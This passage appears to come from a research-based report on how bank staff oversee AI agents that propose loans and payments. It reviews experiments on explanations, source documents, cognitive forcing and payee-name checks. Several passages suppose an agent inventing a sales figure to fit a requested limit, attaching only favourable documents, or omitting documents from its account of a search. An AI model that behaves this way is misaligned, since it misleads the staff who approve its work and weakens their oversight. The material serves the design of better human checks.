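Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The florist's agent might write that February's statement is missing, then conclude that six months of sales support the limit. A checker who reads the reasoning can catch that mistake. In that study, the apparent mismatch between stated and actual decisions changed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers inferred the stated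 decision from free text or read it from an explicit label. A bank that audits its agents for such mismatches should therefore make them record each decision in a fixed field.

Suppose the agent estimated the florist's February sales at $70,000 because that figure brings the average to exactly the limit the shop had requested, but its rationale mentions only Valentine's Day. Fok and Weld would say this omission hardly matters to the decision, and they have a point. February's statement shows sales of $40,000, which refutes the proposal whatever the agent's reason was.

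The agent's real reason for a proposal matters more for later proposals than for the current one. The bank needs to know whether the agent fills gaps with whatever figure supports the request, and reading rationales one at a time is a poor way to find out. The bank could instead rerun the case with a different requested amount. If the February estimate rises to $100,000 when the shop asks for $55,000, the agent is basing the estimate on the request.

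Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, suggests another comparison, originally for models' accounts of human decisions. A second model would see the florist's file and the proposed limit, but not the first agent's work, and write its own case for approval. If that case is just as convincing, the plausibility of the agent's rationale is not evidence of what drove the proposal.

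### What remains unknown about bank staff

None of these experiments tested trained bank staff approving an agent's payments or loans. The participants were mostly online workers and students. The professional advisers in the fund experiment gave advice but did not receive any. Cheng's participants came closest to professionals, but they got fewer than half of the exam questions right on their own, so many of them had little knowledge with which to check the AI's analysis.

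Bank training could make a checker either harder or easier to persuade with a written rationale. A checker who knows that policy requires six monthly statements may count them before reading any argument, but, as Coney warned, one who has read hundreds of good credit memos may be more easily reassured by a memo in the familiar style. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger, or whether either lasts through weeks of routine approvals.

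The AI in these studies was also wrong far more often than a bank would tolerate. It erred on 20% of the mazes, 40% of the LSAT questions and, by design, about half of the fund recommendations. People who see errors that often have more reason to stay alert. But bank staff can lose their jobs over a bad approval, while the fund investors stood to lose a few pence.

A bank could test its own staff by giving two groups the same proposals and evidence, and showing the agent's rationale to only one of them. Even if every decision counted as independent, each group would have to judge about 1,250 bad proposals for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe approval rate from 25% to 30%. If 1% of real proposals are bad, each group would have to review 125,000 proposals to see that many, which would take 312 days for a team that reviews 400 a day. So the bank would have to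 plant the bad proposals, as Coney advises.

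## Whether reviewers use source documents when these are offered

A persuasive rationale does less harm if the checker also reads the documents behind it, such as the florist's five sales statements. In an experiment at the University of Copenhagen, almost all participants opened the documents provided beside an AI's answer, but in an earlier experiment that provided links to websites, most participants never clicked one.

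### Documents that open on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recruited 208 people online to work with a fact-checking AI. Each screen showed a claim, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. It also showed the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and an explanation. Participants could open two boxes on the same screen to see the documents the AI had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Each person judged eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

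Three groups received different explanations. One read why the AI had reached its verdict. Another read what made the AI more or less certain, such as disagreement between the two documents. The third saw only the verdict and the certainty score restated in a sentence.

In an early version of the task, people had to say whether the claim was true, with no time limit. After three trial sessions, the researchers noticed that people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so they changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. A bank might prefer the original behaviour, since a checker who works from the documents alone doesn't depend on the agent, but checking this way takes longer.

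Even in the revised task, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. After each decision, participants marked what they had based it on. They marked the documents 67.8% of the time, the AI's explanation 51.8% and its verdict 41.1%.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
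| Decisions based partly on the documents | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Explanations made people less likely to open every document, but people said they relied on the documents about as often. One document may have been enough for them, or perhaps the explanations quoted the documents and reading a quotation felt like reading the source. The second possibility would be a problem in a bank, where the agent chooses what to quote.

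People's comments suggest that they used the documents when an explanation seemed thin or contradictory, or when they distrusted the AI. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." People who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less often (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more often (0.26). Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that the people most likely to accept a wrong answer are also the least likely to check it against the documents.

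Across the three groups, participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants also chose more research for about a quarter of the correct verdicts, so that choice didn't always mean they had found an error.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the documents let people evaluate the AI successfully. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it had no group without the documents to show how often people would otherwise have followed the wrong verdicts. An unsafe approval rate of 36% is also high for people who mostly opened everything.

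The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources and told participants to treat them all as reasonably reliable. People looked for clues anyway, in the format, the language and especially the statistics, and some trusted a document more because it contained numbers. Because a forger can easily supply numbers, a bank's packet should show where each document came from, such as the bank's own archive or an attachment to yesterday's email.

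### Why people ignored links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured how often 308 people clicked on web links when three appeared below an AI's answer. They clicked at least one link between 22.1% and 28.2% of the time, depending on whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation. Most of them (189) never clicked a link, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered links.

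When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the researchers had found the linked pages relevant and mostly accurate. Someone checking a bank action can likewise open the right document and miss the relevant passage.

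Placement probably explains part of the gap between the two experiments. Opening a box next to the claim takes less effort than following a link to a whole website, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more when checking is easier. Warren and colleagues also note that their explanations referred to particular documents, and that fact-checking may have seemed more important than answering trivia questions. Importance alone is a weak explanation, because in an earlier study they cite, people clicked only about 7% of the time for health questions. The Copenhagen participants also had to decide whether to rely on the AI, which gave them a reason to check.

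Being watched may matter as much as placement. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* describes a study, run before its main experiment, in which 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. They clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, even though the sources were ordinary links. To measure the effect of placement alone, an experiment would have to offer the same documents in both placements, with the same question and instructions.

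Without waiting for that experiment, a bank can set each document to open at the relevant passage and record which documents the checker opens. However, a checker who knows that the bank counts clicks can open a document without reading it.

### True documents, chosen by the agent

The windmill claim came from a quotation taken out of context. The original text said that a poorly placed windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build, but one on a good site could do so within three years. Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could mislead people in the same way, by selecting evidence or using it out of context. Their participants often noticed the missing context, but they had only two short documents to read.

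Suppose the bank's archive holds ten documents about the florist's finances, and the agent attaches two, both favourable. If the florist can afford the higher limit, six of the ten are favourable. If not, only two are. For documents picked at random, the chance that both are favourable is

- 6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3 if the florist can afford it
- 2/10 × 1/9 = 1/45 if it can't

Two favourable documents would therefore make the odds that the florist can afford the limit 15 times higher. But if the agent always picks favourable documents, it attaches two whether or not the florist can afford the limit, and the odds don't change. The checker could read both documents carefully, find them genuine and still learn nothing about the florist. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, for example if it searches for support for the request and stops when it finds some.

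Adding a second AI as a reviewer may not solve this. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked language models to list the evidence for and against claims on which the evidence conflicted, then give a verdict. When the models gave a one-sided verdict, their own lists usually included evidence against it. This was less common for two open models, occurring in 27 of 58 one-sided verdicts for one and 13 of 37 for the other. A checker who sees only the second AI's verdict would miss the contrary evidence it had listed.

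The reviewer's packet should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find, such as February's statement, and what it found but left out, such as a supplier's letter about two late payments. The bank's archive should generate this list from its own search log, because an agent that leaves out a document may also omit it from its account of the search. Even an accurate log doesn't show which searches the agent never ran, and a search may find nothing because the agent misspelled the shop's name. For routine decisions, the bank can reduce both problems by fixing the required documents in advance and having its own software retrieve them.

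### Asking for a judgement first

The order in which a checker sees a summary and its source documents can affect their judgment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash, along with an AI summary. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to contradict the reviews. They estimated that a summary moved people's opinions about 0.9 points in its direction on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position.

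People also rated the reviews as more helpful, so they may not have noticed how much the summary influenced them. Opinions about products have no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. It still gives a bank good reason to show the statements before the agent's summary of them.

A stricter design requires the checker to make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding steps that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. For the florist, the checker would have to enter the average monthly sales from the statements before seeing the agent's figure.

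Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked.

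When the AI was wrong, people in these three groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. But people with no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the three designs removed only part of the harm. The designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting.

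Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy. People found them more complex than the ordinary designs, rating them 2.95 out of 5 for complexity against 2.64. In general, people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong, so a bank that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer may end up with a system whose errors they are more likely to miss. A 30-second wait on each of 400 proposals a day would add 3 hours and 20 minutes.

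Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions instead of delays. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, although participants found the questions about changes more helpful. No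 group did significantly better than the group without questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group even had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than that group. These results therefore give little support for adding such questions to a bank's screen.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, evaluative AI, which presents competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each instead of a recommendation. The usual approach, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend", gives one answer and the reasons for it. With evaluative AI, the florist's packet would show the evidence for and against both the $50,000 limit and waiting until February's statement arrives.

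In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per set, while those who got only a recommendation took 28.9. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

But recommendations lowered how much evidence people wanted before they declared a theme present, and adding an explanation lowered it further. People without a recommendation wanted about as much evidence as people without AI. Knowing more about the task helped participants recognise themes but didn't change how much evidence they wanted. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise offers no protection, though their participants were lay people, not experienced professionals.

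Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a much larger benefit. Their 450 participants reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and had to choose which German legal provision each post broke. One group saw a provision the AI had highlighted, with the AI's reasons. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. A third group had no AI assistance.

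| | Highlighted recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

When the AI was wrong, the researchers also slanted the arguments for and against, giving the wrong provision stronger support and often leaving the alternatives with weak or placeholder text. Most people still chose correctly, so the benefit may have come more from removing the highlight than from the quality of the arguments. The benefit was largest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. A bank would want help with similar errors, such as a payment to the right company's old account. However, people's written reasons for their reports were no better with either kind of AI.

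The difference when the AI was right, 4.7 points, was not statistically significant, but the experiment couldn't rule it out either. If it is real, the design improves overall accuracy only when

28.0 × p > 4.7 × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. That means an error rate above about 14%. For the imagined team with 4 bad proposals among 400, the same rates would mean about one more bad proposal handled correctly each day and 19 more sound ones handled wrongly. The extra 32 seconds per case would add more than three and a half hours of work. A bank could accept that only where errors are costly and the proposals few enough to read slowly, as with large wires to new accounts.

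## Tests on credit decisions: the UK regulator's experiment and loan officers

A credit proposal can be wrong because it uses a false fact, such as listing the florist's February sales as $70,000 when they were $40,000. It can also reason badly from true facts. For example, the agent might average six genuine statements correctly but ignore a supplier's letter about two late payments. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested both kinds of error for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The display that was best for catching bad reasoning was slightly worse for catching false facts.

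### Five credit-card applications

The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine applying for a credit card. Each person judged five applications. For each one, they read the applicant's profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true, and a message from the lender. The message gave the decision and explained how an algorithm had contributed to it. Participants accepted or challenged each decision and earned money for each correct judgement.

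Two of the decisions were sound. The other three rejected applicants who should have got the card:

- In the wrong-data case, the algorithm counted one debt collection account against an applicant whose profile showed none.
- In the one-factor case, it rejected someone who earned £180,000 because of a single debt collection account.
- In the ignored-facts case, it rejected someone for a late payment and heavy use of existing credit, without considering their income of £280,000.

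Participants saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The full data list showed all six items available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but not which items it had used. The factor list showed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether each helped or hurt the application. The third explanation added sources and averages to the factor list. The fourth also stated the exact rule, such as rejecting anyone with a debt collection account in the last 24 months.

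The table shows how many people judged each decision correctly. The figures come from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), before adjustment for age and sex.

| Decision | Full data list | Factor list | Factors with sources and averages | Same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound acceptance | 96.3% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Sound rejection | 93.6% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
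| Wrong data | 92.5% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| One factor | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| Ignored facts | 51.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 31.5% |

People did two to three percentage points worse on the wrong data with the full data list than with the two explanations that listed factors without the rule. On the flawed logic, they did five to 15 points better with the full list than with those two explanations, and up to 20 points better than with the explanation that included the rule.

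### Finding a wrong number

More than nine in ten people challenged the wrong-data decision, whichever explanation they saw. This was the only error they could confirm by comparing the profile with the lender's message on the screen, because the profile showed no debt collection accounts and the message showed one. The wrong number was the only row in the factor list but one of six in the full data list, and Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra rows made it harder to notice.

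The full data list looks worse if people also have to identify what went wrong. Participants who challenged a decision were asked to pick a reason. Among those who challenged the wrong-data decision, 69% of those with the full list said the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table shows that about 64% of all participants with the full list both challenged the decision and identified the cause, compared with 73% to 76% in the other groups. A checker who rejects a loan proposal for the wrong reason may lead the agent to change something that was already correct.

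These high rates depend on the screen showing a true profile. A bank could give its checkers the same advantage by showing the florist's February figure from its own archive next to the agent's figure. If the archive has no February statement, the checker has nothing to compare the agent's figure with, and if the two figures differ, someone has to find out which is right.

### Checking the rule instead of the decision

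The one-factor case shows why a stated rule can mislead. The algorithm followed its rule exactly, and the same rule gave the right answer for another of the five applicants, who had four debt collection accounts, earned about £21,000 and was using 96% of their credit limit. To challenge the high earner's rejection, people had to ask whether the rule made sense for that applicant. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had applied it and deferred to the algorithm on whether it was sound.

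The rule's effect is the experiment's clearest result, because two groups saw identical explanations except for that sentence. Adding it lowered the share of people who challenged the one-factor decision by 12 percentage points, and the share who challenged the ignored-facts decision by five. The advantage of the full data list is harder to explain. The factor list added the algorithm's reasons and left out the data the algorithm hadn't used. Either change could have made people less critical, and the experiment can't separate their effects because no group saw all the data together with the reasons.

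People preferred the explanations that helped them less. Of those who saw the rule, 78.5% said they had enough information, compared with 62.4% of those who saw the full data list. The people who saw the rule were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but they judged 74.7% of the decisions correctly, compared with 82.1% for those who saw the data list.

A packet for the florist could have the same effect if it included the line "Policy: limit no higher than average monthly sales. Passed." A checker may confirm the arithmetic and stop there, even if the supplier's letter is a good reason to refuse. It might help to list relevant facts that the agent did not use next to the policy result. The FCA's results suggest this design, but its experiment did not test it.

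### Choosing a display for the likely errors

If a bank could show only one of these explanations, the choice would depend on which errors were most common. Compared with the full data list, the factor list caught 2.9 points more of the wrong data and, averaged over the two cases of flawed logic, 8.3 points less of the bad reasoning. If d is the share of errors that come from wrong data, the factor list catches more errors overall when

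2.9 × d > 8.3 × (1 − d)

which means d has to be above about 74%. A bank can avoid much of this trade-off by having software compare the agent's figures with the bank's records. The checker's screen could then show the mismatches first and the wider set of facts below them.

The FCA's participants were consumers, not bank staff, and they judged decisions about themselves. A loan officer might know that a high income doesn't guarantee repayment, and might also have good reasons to disagree with the researchers about the ignored-facts case, in which the applicant had paid off only 2% of their credit. The researchers used a simplified model of missed payments to decide which answers were correct.

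All three errors were wrongful rejections, so the experiment doesn't measure the unsafe approval rate. A stated rule might have a larger or smaller effect when the algorithm proposes a bad loan. As in the earlier experiments, errors were far more common than at a bank, affecting three of the five decisions.

### Loan officers who preferred not to know

The FCA's participants earned more by judging correctly, but a bank may pay its staff for something else. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a test of what happens when looking at an explanation could make a profitable decision uncomfortable. Rand (2026) describes the set-up in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Each saw pairs of unemployed borrowers who had asked for $10,000 for living expenses. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's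 risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. The loans were real, and the lender would carry out the choices of randomly selected participants.

Some participants received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Many could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. About 80% looked at the prediction but only about 45% looked at the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which draws on an earlier version of the paper.

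The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap was largest when they knew the explanation might show whether the AI had used race or gender. When Chan hid this information and gave arbitrary details instead, such as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even, the gap almost disappeared. It also faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial.

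Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. People who know that the AI has penalised a borrower for being a woman have to choose between a fair decision and a likely bonus, and they can avoid that choice by not looking at the explanation. Explanations that revealed such a penalty did change decisions, raising the share of people who treated the borrowers equally from about 18% to about 26%, an increase of 7.4 percentage points. Before the study, Chan (2025) registered the choice to view an explanation as a main outcome in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, so the avoidance is less likely to be a chance pattern noticed afterwards.

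The effect of the bonus faded when the explanations were about money alone, so the result doesn't show that a bonus stops people reading explanations in general. A checker may have no such reason to avoid the florist's sales statements. The result is more relevant to a loan refusal that the agent based partly on the applicant's neighbourhood, if the checker suspects this and would have to reopen the file after reading the explanation. A bank that wants checkers to see such information should display it without requiring a click. It will also need someone with no stake in the outcome to audit the decisions, because most of the people who learned of the AI's bias still followed its recommendation.

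Other participants could reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted a biased recommendation. On average, they took 13.3% of earnings from those with a repayment bonus, and the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out about the bias. Avoiding the explanation may have made these people feel better about their choice.

### Undervaluing an explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and earned more if they were right. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate, and again stated how much they would pay to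 learn the AI's reason.

The explanation should have become more valuable, because without it participants couldn't tell whether the gap had caused the high-risk label. If it had, they now knew that the AI had probably misread the gap, and they could discount the label. Otherwise, the certificate was no reason to ignore the label. Yet the price they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan walked them through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

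A checker who knows a customer well could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent proposes refusing a loan to the dental practice, and the checker knows that the practice missed a payment in March because the bank's system was down. That knowledge should change the decision only if the missed payment was an important reason for the refusal. The checker may feel well informed and not check whether it was. The packet could put the main reason at the top, followed by a question about whether the checker knows anything that changes its meaning. The results from Chan's guided participants make this worth trying, although they received an explanation of the logic, not just a prompt.

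### Disagreeing in the right cases

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), published in *Management Science*, reports a field experiment with professional loan evaluators. Some evaluators saw the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation and others didn't. According to Lu in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, seeing the signals did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to correct a mistake.

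The algorithm was already accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators did best when they overrode it because its signals contradicted each other or did not fit the case. Frequent disagreement with it made decisions worse. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm rejected fewer creditworthy borrowers without approving many more who later defaulted. Lu gave no figures for these effects in the interview, so it is unclear whether the gain would justify the cost of a human review.

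This seems to conflict with the FCA result, in which people who saw the algorithm's reasons were worse at challenging flawed logic. Experience may account for some of the difference, and so may the consistency of the FCA's explanations. An algorithm can ignore a £280,000 income and still give reasons that don't contradict each other. Evaluators can find a contradiction by reading the reasons, but to find an omission they need to know what was left out.

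Showing more data together with the reasons may solve this problem. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. The FCA experiment did not include this combination, but an evaluator who reads loan files every day can probably handle more information than a consumer reading a letter.

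### What officers know that the model doesn't

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied when loan officers improve on an AI's proposals. They analysed 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The AI examined more than 20,000 variables and recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then met online for about 30 minutes with the borrower and the employee handling the application before deciding.

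The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan on the officers' terms, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have earned 12,109 yuan by following the AI. The difference is weak evidence that the officers had better judgement. They lent more than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), and the estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. The AI had also recommended refusing 61% of these loans, and for those the researchers had to assume that the lender would have lent the money to someone else. They estimate that the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

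The differences between loans are more informative. Officers had to write down their reasons, so the researchers could see what the officers had learned in the meetings. The table converts the main results into yuan of profit per 100,000 yuan lent, relative to the AI's proposal.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Note describes support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
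| Note explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Borrower and officer come from the same place | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | 41.1% | −700 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Officer decides during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −230 |

Officers added the most when they recorded information that the AI didn't have. One noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. The AI had data on the debts but apparently not on the reason for them. An agent's packet could include space for such facts and list the records the agent has already used, so that the checker can use the meeting with the borrower to find out what is missing. The meeting isn't a fully independent source, since the borrower wants the loan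 and may lie.

Officers did worst with borrowers who had several loans, where the AI may be better at combining many figures. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a similar result from a randomised experiment on car loans, in which an algorithm replaced human underwriters instead of advising them. The algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults, but the two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans.

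The result for document requests could discourage a bank from letting checkers examine the evidence. Chen and colleagues treat such requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, the distrust of an algorithm even when it performs better. But an officer may ask for documents because a case already looks doubtful, and the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other circumstances. They also measured profit only on approved loans, so their data would not include a request that exposed a forged statement and stopped a loan.

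### Paying for volume or for quality

The lender displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and the number of loans approved was an important target. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues added less value, perhaps because they hurried or approved weaker loans to catch up. Unlike Chan's experiment, the loan records don't show whether these officers looked at less information.

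On 1 July 2024 the lender began to evaluate officers on how many loans they approved and how many of their loans from the previous 12 months had defaulted, with equal weight on each. Information about business prospects and family support then became more valuable, and the losses on loans to people from the officer's home area shrank. But the losses linked to algorithm aversion and to falling behind colleagues grew. Fatigue, inferred from busy hours and days around holidays, had a significant effect only after the change.

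The new evaluation may have made officers more careful and more inclined to trust themselves over the AI. The comparison can't establish this, because every officer changed systems at once and the lender separated its loan-approval and sales departments at about the same time.

Default rates would also be a slow measure for a bank whose checkers review an agent's proposals, because a bad loan can take months to fail. Default rates also wouldn't count sound loans that checkers wrongly refused. The bank could test its checkers within days by planting both bad proposals that look sound and sound proposals that look suspicious. If it rewarded checkers only for catching the bad ones, they could earn the most by refusing everything.

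## Payee-name checks and payment warnings: independent data and risk flags in use

The Chinese loan officers improved most on the AI's proposals when they had facts the AI lacked. For a payment, one such fact is the name of the person or company that owns the receiving account. The bank holding that account knows the name, and in the UK and the euro area the sending bank now checks it with that bank before a customer sends a transfer. The UK service is called Confirmation of Payee and the EU one is called Verification of Payee. Both provide independent data, as long as the name entered doesn't come from a forged document.

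### How the receiving bank checks a name

Banks used to route a transfer by its account number alone, and EU law did not require them to verify the payee's name. If a tenant followed a letter that combined the landlord's real name with a thief's account number, the money would go to the thief.

*Verification of Payee*, written by Kirchmann for the Euro Banking Association, an industry body, describes how the new check works. The payer gives their bank the payee's name and account number, and the bank passes both to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares them with its customer records and returns a result, which the payer sees before deciding whether to go ahead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the payer's bank to run the check as soon as it has the details and before it lets the payer authorise the transfer.

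An agent at the payer's bank can't edit the records behind the result, because another bank keeps them. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results, and Ulster Bank gives UK customers the same four:

| Result | What the receiving bank found | What the payer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Go ahead if the payment is otherwise right |
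| Close match | The name is similar | Compare the real account name, which the screen shows, with the intended payee |
| No match | The name is different | Contact the payee before paying |
| Unavailable | Nothing, because no comparison took place | Treat the account as unchecked |

A close match can come from a missing accent, a different transliteration or a nickname. Ulster Bank also gives this result when the payer has chosen "personal" for a business account or the reverse. In the UK, a full match covers the account type and any reference as well as the name and number, according to first direct's *Confirmation of Payee*. A checker should therefore see which detail differed. If a property company's new account is a personal one, someone should phone the company, even if the name looks right.

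The dental practice pays its rent by dollar wire, which neither service covers, but a similar payment in euros shows how the check would work. If the forged letter gives the landlord's name and someone else's account number, the receiving bank returns "no match". Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes this swap of account numbers as a fraud the check can stop. The payer can still authorise the transfer, because the EU regulation forbids banks from letting the check block authorisation.

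### Which payments get a check

Banks in the euro area have had to offer payee-name checks since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries with other currencies have until 9 July 2027. The checks began in the UK in 2019, and the Payment Systems Regulator reports that more than 320 organisations now offer them. They cover over 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, one of the UK's main payment systems, and banks complete more than 2 million checks a day.

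These figures don't cover some of the payments a company might hand to an agent. Wise, a money-transfer company, tells customers that Confirmation of Payee doesn't support Bacs, another UK payment system. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) describes Bacs as carrying salaries, pensions and supplier payments. In the EU, businesses may opt out of the check when they submit many payments as a package. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* reports that some businesses fear the check would slow their payment files, though the software supplier Tietoevry considers this fear misplaced.

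A business that lets an agent prepare its payment files has good reason not to opt out of payee-name checks, because it is possible that no one has typed or read the account numbers. Modulr (2025), a payments company, requires approvers to click a "Check Payees" button before they can approve a single or batch euro payment, so they see the result while they can still refuse.

### What the checks have prevented

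Official figures describe the use of these services much better than their effect. Latvia's central bank processed 57.4 million checks in the first five months. In a February 2026 survey, 68% of the population had noticed a name check when making a transfer. Half of those people, or about a third of the population, said such checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. The survey doesn't show how many of those transfers were frauds, typing errors, or sound payments to someone with a second surname.

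The Payment Systems Regulator calls Confirmation of Payee a significant success in preventing fraud, but the figures it gives are about coverage and refunds. It also reports an estimated fall of £73 million a year in losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves. Frontier Economics attributes this fall to a different policy, the duty to reimburse victims, which began in October 2024. The evaluation covers reimbursement and the publication of banks' fraud data, so its estimate doesn't measure the effect of name checks.

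In France, fraud on bank transfers rose by €130 million in 2025, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The increase is weak evidence about whether payee-name checks work, because banks had to offer them only for the last 12 weeks of the year.

### What a match does not prove

A match shows that a name and an account number belong together, not that the payer owes the money, the amount is right or the account holder is honest. Euro Security's *Introduction of Verification of Payee (VoP)* points out that criminals can persuade victims to pay into a money mule's account under its correct name. A money mule is someone whose account criminals use to move stolen money. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, lists invoice redirection among the scams in which the payment instruction is technically valid but the payer has been deceived.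 Scams that deceive the payer now account for most of the value of fraudulent transfers in the EU.

A name check can give the checker false reassurance if the AI agent took the payee's name from a forged document. Suppose the forged letter tells the dental practice to pay its rent to a new managing agent, Northgate Lettings, and the forger controls a genuine account in that name. The AI agent copies the name and account number from the letter, and the receiving bank correctly returns a match. Checking the account against the landlord's name in the lease would have returned "no match". The screen should therefore show the source of the name next to the result.

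Requiring the payee's name to match the lease would sometimes cause a false alarm, because some landlords hire managing agents. But it is worth making a phone call when the same letter gives both a new payee and a new account.

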